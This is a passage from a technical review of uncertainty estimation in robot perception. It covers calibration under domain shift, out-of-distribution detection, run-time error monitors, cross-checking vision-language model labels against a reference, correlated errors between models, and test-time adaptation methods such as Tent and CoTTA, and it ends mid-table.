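The sub-ensemble was still the best at locating errors in clear images and in fog. Landgraf and colleagues flagged a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the image's median. This flags about half of every image, so flagging as many pixels at random would catch about 50% of the errors. In fog, the plain network caught 80% of the errors and the sub-ensemble 89%. In rain, the figures were 81% and 83%, so even the sub-ensemble treated about one wrong pixel in six as reliable.

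Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained encoders, including versions of DINOv3, on satellite images with simulated corruptions such as cloud. Under the most severe cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence predictions would have withheld almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles, whose members again shared an unchanged encoder, counteracted the decline. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from its training examples, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

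Pretraining on similar images did not help either. On two of the datasets, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.44 under cloud, compared with 0.25 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 on clean images. Thick cloud can hide the ground completely, so no network could be accurate there, but a well-calibrated one would have low confidence.

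Evidence from image classification is more encouraging. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift with every correction method tested, and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than model size.

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, did not find the same advantage for segmentation, although they had trouble training their DINOv2 model. They trained networks with three backbones on Cityscapes or on VIPER, a set of simulated driving images, tested each network on both datasets, and tried 39 ways of producing uncertainty scores. Compared with the plain network, results ranged from 100% worse to tens of per cent better, and no combination of dataset and backbone showed reliable improvement. Absolute performance fell sharply when networks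 were tested on the dataset they had not been trained on. Smith and Ferrie advise starting with the plain network in a setting where mistakes are not critical.

### Recalibrating without labels from the site

In the 2025 classification study, temperature scaling worked better when the images used to set its constant included some objects outside the classifier's list of categories. This version gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on 6 of 8 datasets. The extra images presumably favour a higher temperature, which lowers the model's confidence on every image.

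Unlabelled images from the new site allow a more specific correction. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small second network to choose a separate temperature for every pixel. In each round, a temporary copy of the segmentation network trains on its own rescaled scores as if they were labels. The method then tests the copy on images that mix labelled training scenes with scenes from the new domain, and adjusts the temperatures to reduce the copy's error. Across several benchmarks, this significantly improved calibration on the new domain and made the labels more accurate.

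However, the reference labels for the parts of a test image that come from the new domain are the network's own top predictions. If the network confidently labels slurry as firm ground, the procedure may count that label as correct.

### Vision-language models and the CATWAY study

Vision-language models also have calibration problems. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with no training for the task had an average ECE of 4.43% across ten image classification benchmarks. Its ECE was 1.60% on a dataset of general objects and 9.12% on satellite images, so the average is a poor guide to how far to trust the model's confidence in a quarry.

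Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, tested directly whether calibration fitted in one domain carries over to another, though for written instructions rather than camera images. A language model reads a description of a scene and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. A decision rule then has the robot carry it out, ask a question or refuse. In the simplest version, confidence comes from asking the model ten times and counting the answers. The method adds a small number ν to each of the four counts, so that ten votes for "clear" do not produce complete certainty:

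p(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

Derner assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake, including 1 for an unnecessary question and 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction. With these penalties, the robot acts on a unanimous vote only if ν is below 5/12, which corresponds to a probability above 0.893. Derner fitted ν on 432 household instructions, then applied it unchanged to instructions for a production cell and a mobile robot.

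The study covered three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. For four of the six configurations, the fixed value was about as good as one refitted on the new instructions. One result was inconclusive, and calibration failed to transfer for Gemma 4 without reasoning. Its ν was 0.447, which gives a probability of 0.886, just too low for the robot to act. That caution was justified in the household test, where 38 of the model's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new domains all 42 such votes were right, but the robot would have asked about every one. The next lower ν that Derner tried, 0.398, would have cut the average cost in these domains from 0.271 to 0.039.

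The new instructions were easier than the household ones, so the failure led to needless questions. A robot that moved to a harder site would instead act on votes that are wrong more often than the fitted value implies. Derner also cites earlier work in which corrections fitted on one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers.

The full CATWAY system combines the vote with the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Its cost stayed low in the new domains, and it chose to carry out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. A rule based on prediction sets did about as well outside the household domain, even though its formal guarantee no longer applied there. The models made decisions only on text, and no robot carried them out.

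### Wrong distances

A network that estimates distance is calibrated if the error margins it predicts match its actual errors. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) divide each error by the standard deviation the network predicted. If the margins are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of the results lie between −1 and 1. Their training method adds a penalty when a batch of results departs from that pattern. It gave better calibration than earlier methods on road-scene depth and object detection, but the researchers explicitly assumed little distribution shift.

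Results for newer models are mixed. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth* (2025) shows an indoor scene in which Depth Anything V2, a foundation model for depth, used with dropout sampling, had high uncertainty where its distances were wrong. One scene is weak evidence, and some errors come from the image itself. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested 12 depth networks on 404 photographs of misleading scenes, such as a monitor displaying a video frame. The scenes fooled the networks in 33.4% of cases.

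A second camera 63 mm away resolved only a minority of these images, and the paper's proposed system gives no answer for the rest. That is sensible if the robot can move to get a better view.

Stereo cameras can misjudge distance when they view repeated patterns. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates distance from how far the point has shifted between them. On a row of identical stripes, several shifts fit equally well, and each gives a different distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns produced wrong depths across multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, a pattern on the back of a car made part of it appear close enough to trigger automatic braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said this can also happen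 naturally, for example with the stripes on a fence.

The university's announcement gives no confidence scores for these systems, so it does not show whether a robot would have received a warning. That probably depends heavily on how the system calculates confidence. According to *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025), all matches are equally poor on a blank surface, whereas a repeated pattern produces several false matches that look good. A score based on the quality of the best match would therefore be low for a blank wall and high for a fence. Comparing the best match with the next best would reveal the ambiguity. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) still lists repetitive, textureless and hidden regions among the difficult cases for stereo networks.

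The Florida team changed the conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids wrong matches, and also modified the AI models. Rampazzi argues that these changes address the cause, unlike training on more examples of difficult patterns.

### Objects and places absent from training

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen limit. The simplest version treats an input as unfamiliar when its largest softmax value is low. This method works poorly for obstacles. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained several networks on 200 Cityscapes images and tested them on photographs of real road obstacles that were absent from training. The networks that used softmax confidence classified 63% to 77% of the obstacle pixels as traversable ground. Their confidence was high on the obstacles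 and low only along the boundaries between classes.

The bicycle robot's own network compares each pixel's features with a typical example of each class and uses the similarity as its confidence score. It still mistook 56% of obstacle pixels for traversable ground, although this fell to 35% with 3 classes instead of 19. The same reduction in classes raised SegFormer's rate from 63% to 69%. The confidence score did help with mapping. When the robot gave low-confidence predictions less weight, its map stayed consistent over several laps. Without this weighting, poor predictions from fast turns gradually corrupted the map.

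*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison but learns where to set the limit from unlabelled images of the new place. The method creates two versions of an image by changing its framing and colours. If the network assigns a point the same class in both versions, training treats the label as probably right. If the classes differ, the network learns to mark that kind of region as uncertain. At run time, the method needs only one pass through the network.

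The researchers tested the method on more than 700 labelled images from three settings, ranging from dense city to off-road. In the hardest setting, it beat other uncertainty and out-of-distribution methods by up to 10.7% in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates wrong pixels from correct ones. In one example, it marked a horse on the road, which was not among its classes, as uncertain. The method misses errors that persist through every change of framing and colour. If a flooded track looks like asphalt in both versions, the method treats the wrong label as confident and correct.

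Smith and Ferrie also found that comparing a frame with earlier frames worked very well for detecting unfamiliar objects. They call this partly an artefact of their test, because the objects were added to the test images and did not appear in the earlier frames. A fallen cable that a robot approaches slowly would appear in the earlier frames too.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is software that watches a perception system during use and can hand control to a person or a simpler system. The survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describes several kinds of trigger. Each has a blind spot:

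| Trigger | Example | Errors it is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resemblance to past failures | A second network learns which image patches caused an obstacle detector to fail | New kinds of failure |
| Inconsistent results | One stereo camera's image yields an object and the other's does not, or a laser scan shows a road edge that the segmentation lacks | Mistakes that both sources share |
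| Low confidence | The members of an ensemble disagree | Confident mistakes |
| Unusual activity inside the network | The activation pattern differs from those recorded in training | Mistakes on inputs that look familiar |

Even a good monitor can raise many false alarms, because most frames contain no serious mistake. Suppose a network processes 4.8 frames a second and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. In an hour, that is about 173 bad frames out of 17,280. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad frames and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would raise about 156 correct alarms and 855 false ones. Consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms often come in runs, and the operator might face a few dozen interruptions rather than hundreds.

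A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms but let more mistakes through. How well the limit works also depends on the images engineers use to set it. A limit based on summer images could trigger an alarm in every frame after the first snow, even where the network still labels the ground correctly. The opposite happened in the cloud tests by Lehmann and colleagues, where most answers were wrong but low confidence would have triggered almost no alarms.

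Some alarms correctly identify an uncertain label that makes no difference to where the robot can drive. The network of Williams and colleagues marked the horse as uncertain, but also unfamiliar greenery that it could not consistently classify as either vegetation or terrain. A heavy vehicle that can drive over both would waste time by stopping there.

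## Experiments with several perception models on one robot

A monitor can flag when two models disagree, but the robot still has to decide what to put in its map. It can discard whatever contradicts a reference chosen beforehand. Heckman, Biggie and colleagues (2026) tested this option on recorded data in *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, using the reference to check a vision-language model (VLM).

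### Checking a vision-language model against a reference

The map consists of elements, such as objects or small blocks of space. The VLM receives part of a camera image and outputs a label for the element there, such as "car", with a confidence score. The reference, which the paper calls the geometric channel, covers fewer classes but has a known error rate. Despite this name, it supplies class labels in the experiments, which come from human annotators or a segmentation network.

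For each element and label, the map stores two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of evidence for and against the label. Both start at 1. The estimated probability that the label is right is α/(α + β), so it starts at 0.5. The label enters the final map if this probability rises above 0.5.

The system first calibrates the VLM separately for each class. Whenever the reference can check a VLM label, the system records the VLM's confidence and whether the label was right, so nobody has to annotate extra images. From these records it calculates a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how much more often the VLM gives this confidence when the label is right than when it is wrong. The update is then:

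new α = α + wΛ/(1 + Λ)

new β = β + w/(1 + Λ)

The weight w is at most 1 and shrinks when the class has few records. With w = 1 and Λ = 5, a first label moves α to 1.83 and β to 1.17, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.61. With Λ = 0.5, the same label would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.44.

The second mechanism is refusal, which runs before the update. The software compares the VLM's label with the reference's class for the same element at the same moment, using a prewritten table of which classes agree. For example, a VLM label of "car" agrees with car, truck or bus, while "pedestrian" contradicts car. If the label contradicts the reference, the system leaves α and β unchanged and logs the disagreement. If the reference supports the VLM's label within the next ten steps, the system marks the disagreement as resolved but still does not count the refused label. If the reference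 has no comparable class, the label goes through to the calibrated update.

The system also guards against mistakes that pass the check. It holds back any update that would change the belief sharply until later labels support it, and it keeps a log that lets an engineer undo the effect of a single label.

Heckman and colleagues tested the method on KITTI-360, a set of street drives recorded from a car, and on 50 indoor scenes from ScanNet. The table gives IoU computed over map elements instead of pixels.

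| Method | Car | Pedestrian | Traffic sign | KITTI-360 mean | ScanNet mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes weighted by raw confidence | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.096 | 0.196 | 0.140 |
| Majority over a moving time window | 0.603 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.235 | 0.000 |
| Calibration alone | 0.331 | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.180 | 0.345 |
| Calibration and refusal | 0.796 | 0.211 | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.884 |

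### Why calibration alone did badly

The calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 to 0.01 on 3,699 held-out examples. Yet only 43.9% of the elements that the calibrated map marked as cars on KITTI-360 were cars. With refusal added, 99.7% were.

A calibrated score gives the average accuracy of a group of labels, so the map cannot use it to separate wrong "car" labels from right ones with the same score. The reference adds information about one element at one moment.

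The update rule probably made things worse. Since the probability starts at the threshold, a single label with Λ slightly above 1 is enough to put an element in the map. Λ also doesn't account for how common the class is. If a fifth of the elements are cars, the prior odds that an element is a car are 0.25, and a label with Λ = 3 raises them to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The map's probability instead starts at 50% and rises to 58%, so the map accepts the label. If the VLM repeats the label in later frames, the map's probability rises towards 75%, even if every repetition comes from the same mistake.

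The 99.7% precision for cars on KITTI-360 is unsurprising, because the same human annotations served both as the system's reference and as the ground truth for scoring it. The system therefore discarded car labels that contradicted the ground truth. Even so, only 21.2% of the elements it marked as pedestrians were correct. Many of the wrong ones were presumably in places where the reference had no labels to compare them with. On ScanNet, a filter removed labels of the wrong class before any method received them, so the IoU only measures how many of the real objects each method found.

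### An ordinary segmentation network as the reference

A working robot has no human labels, so the more useful test replaced them with the output of Mask2Former, a segmentation network that the researchers used without further training. Its mIoU was 0.427 and 0.449 on two of the five drives. Each entry below gives the result with human labels, then with Mask2Former.

| Class | Precision | Recall | IoU |
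| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.997 → 0.983 | 0.798 → 0.795 | 0.796 → 0.784 |
| Pedestrian | 0.212 → 0.187 | 0.980 → 0.822 | 0.211 → 0.180 |
| Traffic sign | 0.608 → 0.532 | 0.877 → 0.532 | 0.560 → 0.362 |
| Mean | 0.606 → 0.567 | 0.885 → 0.717 | 0.522 → 0.442 |

The method kept about three quarters of its lead over calibration alone. Results for cars hardly changed, but the share of traffic signs in the map fell from 88% to 53%. Signs are small, and if the segmentation network labels a sign as part of the building behind it, the system rejects a correct VLM label.

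None of the six methods that Heckman and colleagues compared builds the map from the reference alone. For cars, Mask2Former without any VLM might do about as well. A robot needs the VLM mainly for things that the reference cannot name, and for those the refusal step has no correct reference label to check against. When the VLM correctly labels a fallen cable that the reference labels as road, the system refuses the correct label if its table of agreeing classes lists road as contradicting cable, and otherwise accepts it on calibration alone.

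The VLM also helps with compound searches, which combine its labels with facts such as an object's speed or its distance from a crossing. When the researchers asked the VLM directly for "moving car in traffic", it marked 965 elements, of which 5 were right. The combined system found those 5 and made no mistakes. These results cover only the 2,295 elements on which the two could be compared. Across all 3,910, the combined system had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of zero on the same search.

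Heckman and colleagues also replaced the VLM, LLaVA-1.6, with Qwen3-VL. The calibrated methods' Brier scores (the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome) changed by at most 0.004, while the other methods' scores worsened by 0.06 to 0.11. They conclude that the calibrated methods need no retuning after a software update. But the calibrated methods scored between 0.240 and 0.247, and a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The calibrated methods therefore had little accuracy to lose on this test, which paired a confident first observation with a weaker second one.

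The experiments used exact recorded positions and assumed that map elements do not move, which excludes moving objects. Neither dataset contains rough ground, and no robot used the resulting maps to drive.

### Vehicles that share detections

Mismatched confidence scores also cause problems when vehicles share detections, as machines from several makers might on one building site. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, studied cars that each run their own detector on laser scans and share the resulting boxes and scores. The usual way to merge these is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the boxes that overlap it. Because it uses only the order of the scores, an overconfident detector's box can replace a better one. In the study, the PointPillars detector was right far more often than its scores implied, so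 its good boxes were at risk of being deleted.

Each maker corrects its own detector's score s with the function

c(s) = 1 − (1 − s^a)^b

and fits a and b on a public labelled dataset, which keeps the detector's design private. The function never decreases, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Suppose an underconfident detector gives its box 0.6 and an overconfident one gives a competing box 0.8. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the first score becomes 0.77. With a = 3 and b = 1, the second becomes 0.51, and the merge now keeps the first box. A further step raises the score of any box that overlaps other high-scoring boxes.

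Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated traffic with two to seven cars. The table gives average precision, where a box counts as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.7.

| Method | Same detector in all cars | Same design, different weights | Different designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One car alone | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Sharing network features | 0.815 | 0.677 | 0.571 |
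| Sharing boxes with raw scores | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| Sharing boxes with calibrated scores | not reported | 0.734 | 0.776 |
| Calibrated scores and overlap step | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.784 |

Most of the gain comes from calibration. Sharing features, the numbers a network computes internally, works best among identical detectors, but it was worse than not cooperating when the detectors had different designs. The calibrator depends on the public dataset resembling the roads where the cars drive, and the test did not examine how it performs when the two differ.

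Later work on mixed fleets either makes features compatible or avoids sharing them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP*, train small converters that translate each car's features into a common format. Training takes an average of 2.36 GPU hours per additional car, compared with 17.07 for existing methods. *HyDRA* (2026) shares features only among cars with matching models and uses final detections from the rest. *CoSDH* (2025) handles the overconfidence problem more crudely, multiplying the scores of other cars' boxes by a factor below 1 to make them less likely to replace the car's own.

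*Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (Bae and Ahn, 2026) returns to having cars send only boxes and scores, about 120 bytes per car per frame. The receiving car turns them into features its own network can use, so it can work with a detector not seen during training. On real recordings, the method's average precision was 35.91% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method's.

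### How often different models make the same mistake

Calibration makes the models' scores comparable, but their agreement counts as extra evidence only if their errors are at least partly independent. Several studies have measured how independent the errors are. The camera and laser figure below is calculated from counts of detected objects.

| Models compared | Source | Correlation between errors |
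| --- | --- | --- |
| Two image classifiers with the same training images | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Two image classifiers with separate training images | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| VLMs from the same family | Bugaud | 0.67 |
| VLMs from different families | Bugaud | 0.53 |
| A camera detector and a laser detector | Cao and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Five classifiers, each with its own view of an object | Gottschalk and colleagues | about 0.25 |

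Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out what such figures mean for safety. If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability of about ρp + p². With p = 1%, independent networks would fail together once in 10,000 cases, while networks with ρ = 0.25 would do so about 26 times. At that correlation, adding the second network cuts failures by a factor of about 4 instead of 100.

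One study trained small networks on images of handwritten letters and everyday objects. Giving two networks different designs barely changed the correlation between their errors, but training them on separate images lowered it. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reached the same conclusion with larger networks, and suggests that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues found in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans* (2020) that different networks share more errors with one another than different people do.

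Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letter images by how confident the two networks were, and found that their errors overlapped more at higher confidence. In the most confident quarter, the errors coincided almost perfectly, even when the networks had been trained on separate images. In the least confident eighth, the correlation was 0.27. A second network on the same camera would therefore help least with confident mistakes. The exact figures are uncertain because the confident groups contain few errors, and small images of letters differ greatly from what a robot would see in a quarry.

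Training two networks to make different mistakes helped only a little. A mild penalty on shared errors raised their joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, but the strongest penalty cut the average accuracy of the individual networks from 91% to about 72%.

VLMs show a similar pattern on harder questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs and estimated that together they carry as much information as fewer than three independent models. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.70%, against 86.29% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the models belong to one family and have a correlation of 0.67, so they are worth about 1.4 independent votes, although a simple count gives them five.

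Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on that 2.5% from 0 to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, which roughly cancelled the gain. A more elaborate method that learns to rank the candidate answers raised overall accuracy by 0.68 points. Voting cannot help when every model is wrong. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 test questions that three separately trained VLMs all answered incorrectly with high confidence, and altering the relevant part of the image hardly affected their answers.

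Detectors that use different sensors do better, though their errors are still not independent. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a laser detector on 187,544 labelled objects from street scenes. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the laser detector found 22.4%, and both missed 31.2%. Independent detectors with the same success rates would both have missed 21%. Distance explains some of the excess, because far objects are hard for both detectors. But even within 10 m, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

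Jin and colleagues' system, PACT, counts outputs from the same source only once. They also tested a rule that makes the robot ask a person when too few separate sources support an action. In 2,400 of 31,200 simulated decisions about handing over an object, they made all sources agree on a wrong action.

Because the rule required three separate groups of sources and the simulation had only two, the robot asked for confirmation whenever confident, unanimous sources reached this check, even when they were right. The rule no longer made a difference once the researchers removed the constructed cases, although grouping still ranked decisions somewhat better than counting every output separately. In tests on recorded data, PACT let through 47 of 57 correct actions proposed by one VLM.

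### When the reference is wrong

Checking perception models against a reference is only as reliable as the reference itself. Laser scanners can register tall grass as an obstacle, and they can miss clear glass, which lets most of the beam through, and still water, which reflects it away from the scanner. In the counts by Cao and colleagues, 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians were found by the camera detector but not by the laser detector. A system that treated space as empty wherever the laser detector found nothing would discard all of these detections.

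Radar would be a worse reference for small objects. *TransCAR* (2023) found that the radar on the same fleet missed 36% of labelled cars and 78% of labelled pedestrians, partly because the sensors are mounted low and have a narrow vertical field of view. Heckman and colleagues' method accepts a label when the reference has no data, so it avoids deleting objects merely because data is missing, but it also can't catch false labels there.

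A fault in the reference can also go unnoticed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that when the recorded position of one sensor relative to another is wrong, each sensor still appears to work normally, but their measurements no longer line up. A correct "pedestrian" label would then be placed on a patch of road next to the person and would disagree with the reference.

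Heckman and colleagues answer that a reference can be imperfect as long as its errors are well understood. The Mask2Former test supports this for street scenes, where an average segmentation network still greatly improved the map. The argument is weaker on a new site, where the VLM is most likely to need checking but a segmentation network's error rate is unknown until someone measures it.

Another response is to avoid relying on a single reference. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes two complete channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and laser scanners, each meant to drive the car safely on its own. Mud on a camera lens would disable one channel but not the other. The proposal's large safety gain depends on treating the channels as independent, and the overlap measured on street scenes suggests that the real gain would be smaller.

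The choice of reference can also vary from place to place. Cao and colleagues mapped how reliable each sensor is at each distance and direction, and fed the map to four existing camera-laser detectors. Adding the map raised mean average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain for the detector that already adapted best. On one detector, more than half of the gain came from the density of laser returns, which a robot can measure as it drives. When a cone or pedestrian has fewer than five returns, their analysis favours the camera, but with only 54% to 67% confidence. The map leaves out weather and lighting, which no dataset records for each object.

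In their grass trial, Jiao and colleagues let the VLM override the laser geometry, which would be dangerous if the grass hid a rock.

The right order also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a map used for finding parked cars, rejecting a doubtful label does little harm. But if the label is "water" and the reference reports firm ground, rejecting the label could send the robot into a pond. A more careful rule would use the reference to reject only labels that make ground look safer, and would keep every warning from either source. The robot would then get more false warnings. If each source reports a false obstacle in 1% of frames, and rarely in the same ones, the robot would get a false warning in nearly 2% of frames.

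## Adaptation tested on recorded image streams

Monitors and cross-checks can detect a problem, but they don't make the robot's networks more accurate. Test-time adaptation is meant to do so by updating the networks during use. As the example of the two quarries showed, an update based on unlabelled images is not guaranteed to help, so researchers have to measure how often it does. They usually feed recorded images to the network in a fixed order and compare it with a frozen copy.

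### Tent

Most later methods build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. Tent changes a network so that its predictions have lower entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the classes:

H = −Σ_k p(class k) × ln p(class k)

Entropy is zero when one class has a score of 1 and highest when all classes have equal scores. The reason for lowering it is that predictions with lower entropy were more often right on the corrupted images in the paper's tests.

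If a network gives a patch a probability of 0.6 for firm ground and 0.4 for water, the entropy H is 0.673. The gap g between the network's raw scores for the two classes is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to this gap is −g × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.097, so widening the gap lowers the entropy. A training step of size 1 widens the gap to 0.503, and the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. This calculation doesn't use the true label, so if the patch is water, the step makes the network more confident in a wrong answer.

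Tent can still raise accuracy because all pixels share the parameters it updates. With two classes, a pixel affects those parameters most when its score is about 0.82, where its effect is 2.3 times as large as at 0.6. Fairly confident predictions therefore dominate the update, which also changes the less confident ones. This helps when the fairly confident predictions are mostly right.

The parameters in question make up less than 1% of the network and sit in its normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of features:

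x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Tent discards their training values and recalculates them from the current batch. If fog lowers a channel's mean from 5 to 3 and its standard deviation from 2 to 1, a reading of 4 changes from below average (−0.5) to above average (+1). The scale γ and shift β are learned parameters, and Tent adjusts them with one entropy-minimization step per batch. This step comes after the prediction, so it doesn't affect the output until the next batch.

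On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, recalculating the statistics gave an error of 49.9%, and adding Tent's entropy step lowered it to 44.0%. For a segmentation network trained on GTA and tested on Cityscapes, the score rose from 28.8 to 31.4 with recalculated statistics and to 35.8 with Tent. But when a network trained on plain handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, because the network was wrong too often at the start for its own predictions to be useful training labels.

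### CoTTA

Tent's original tests mostly covered one kind of change at a time, whereas a robot may drive from fog into darkness and then rain. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) designed CoTTA for such sequences in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains on every image and a teacher that supplies the training labels and the final answers. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

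teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

With the usual α of 0.999, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way toward the student at each update, so one bad update hardly affects it. When the original network has low confidence on an image, the teacher also averages its predictions over altered copies of that image. After every update, each of the student's weights has a 1% chance of returning to its original value, so a weight drifts for about 100 steps on average between resets.

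On small corrupted photographs, the frozen network's error was 43.5% and Tent's was 20.7%. The averaged teacher lowered the error to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoring lowered it to 16.2%.

The segmentation test is closer to a robot's situation. A SegFormer network trained on Cityscapes labelled real driving images from the ACDC dataset one at a time, with 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers repeated this sequence ten times. The table gives the mIoU.

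| Method | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 | All conditions and rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| New statistics only | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent | 40.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 41.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

Tent never clearly beat the frozen network, and by the last round it had lost more than 10 points at night. The whole test has 16,000 images, which a robot processing 4.8 frames a second would get through in less than an hour. The researchers attributed part of the decline to SegFormer, which has only one normalisation layer of the type that Tent was designed for. CoTTA stayed stable but gained only 1.9 points over the frozen network, and it required running and training a second network.

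### Collapse and resets

Tent minimises the entropy of a network's predictions, so a network that labelled every pixel "firm ground" with a score of 1 would achieve the best possible value, zero. Adapted networks do drift towards useless answers over long streams. Researchers say a network has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen copy.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed that earlier tests were too short to reveal this. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually replaces another while the difficulty for a frozen network stays the same. At 4.8 frames a second, such a stream would last about 18 days. On the streams of medium difficulty, the frozen network classified 17.3% of images correctly, CoTTA 7.7% and Tent 1.4%.

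Only one existing method, EATA, stayed above the frozen network in these tests, scoring 35.4%. EATA skips images with high entropy and images that resemble earlier ones, and it penalises changes to important weights. When the network was a vision transformer instead, even EATA scored below the frozen copy (38.5% against 42.0%).

The researchers then tried a much simpler method, running EATA without its penalty and restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps. This version had collapsed to 1.1% accuracy without resets, but it reached 38.9% with them and matched or beat every earlier method on all the benchmarks. Resets lose little accuracy because the method peaks after about 200 steps and then slowly declines.

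In a separate test, resetting every 500 or every 2,000 steps gave nearly the same accuracy as resetting every 1,000. But each step used 64 images, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000 images, or 3.7 hours at 4.8 frames a second. At that rate, a robot that updates on every frame would reach 1,000 steps in three and a half minutes, and its engineers would have to find a suitable interval again.

### What later methods changed

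Later work tried to keep the network close to its original weights without discarding everything it had learned while adapting. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) averages the adapted weights with the original ones after every step. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the network whenever its outputs drift too far, instead of at fixed intervals. On streams of a million images, this was 2 to 3 points more accurate than resetting at fixed intervals.

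*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) examines why an averaged teacher such as CoTTA's eventually fails. After n steps, the original weights make up a share αⁿ of the teacher. With α at 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next student as labels.

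Their remedy is to freeze the teacher and let only the student adapt. They tested this on ImageNet-C, using CoTTA's training objective without its other safeguards. With the averaged teacher, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through the images but 7.9% when the sequence ran 20 times. With a frozen teacher, it was 28.8% and 31.3%.

The frozen teacher also limits how much the student can learn. With batches of 64 images, using it instead of the averaged teacher cut the full CoTTA method's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 35.4%. Over 100 repetitions, however, even a more slowly updated averaged teacher ended with much lower accuracy than the frozen one. A team would have to know how long its robot will run before choosing between them.

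### Small and unbalanced batches

A single camera running at 4.8 frames a second takes 13 seconds to collect 64 frames. Sójka and colleagues compared batches of 64 and 10 images on five long classification streams. The last column shows one of the five, DomainNet-126, where a network trained on photographs had to recognise objects in other kinds of picture, such as sketches. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

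| Method | Average, 64 images | Average, 10 images | DomainNet-126, 10 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 36.4 | 36.4 | 54.7 |
| New statistics only | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.6 |
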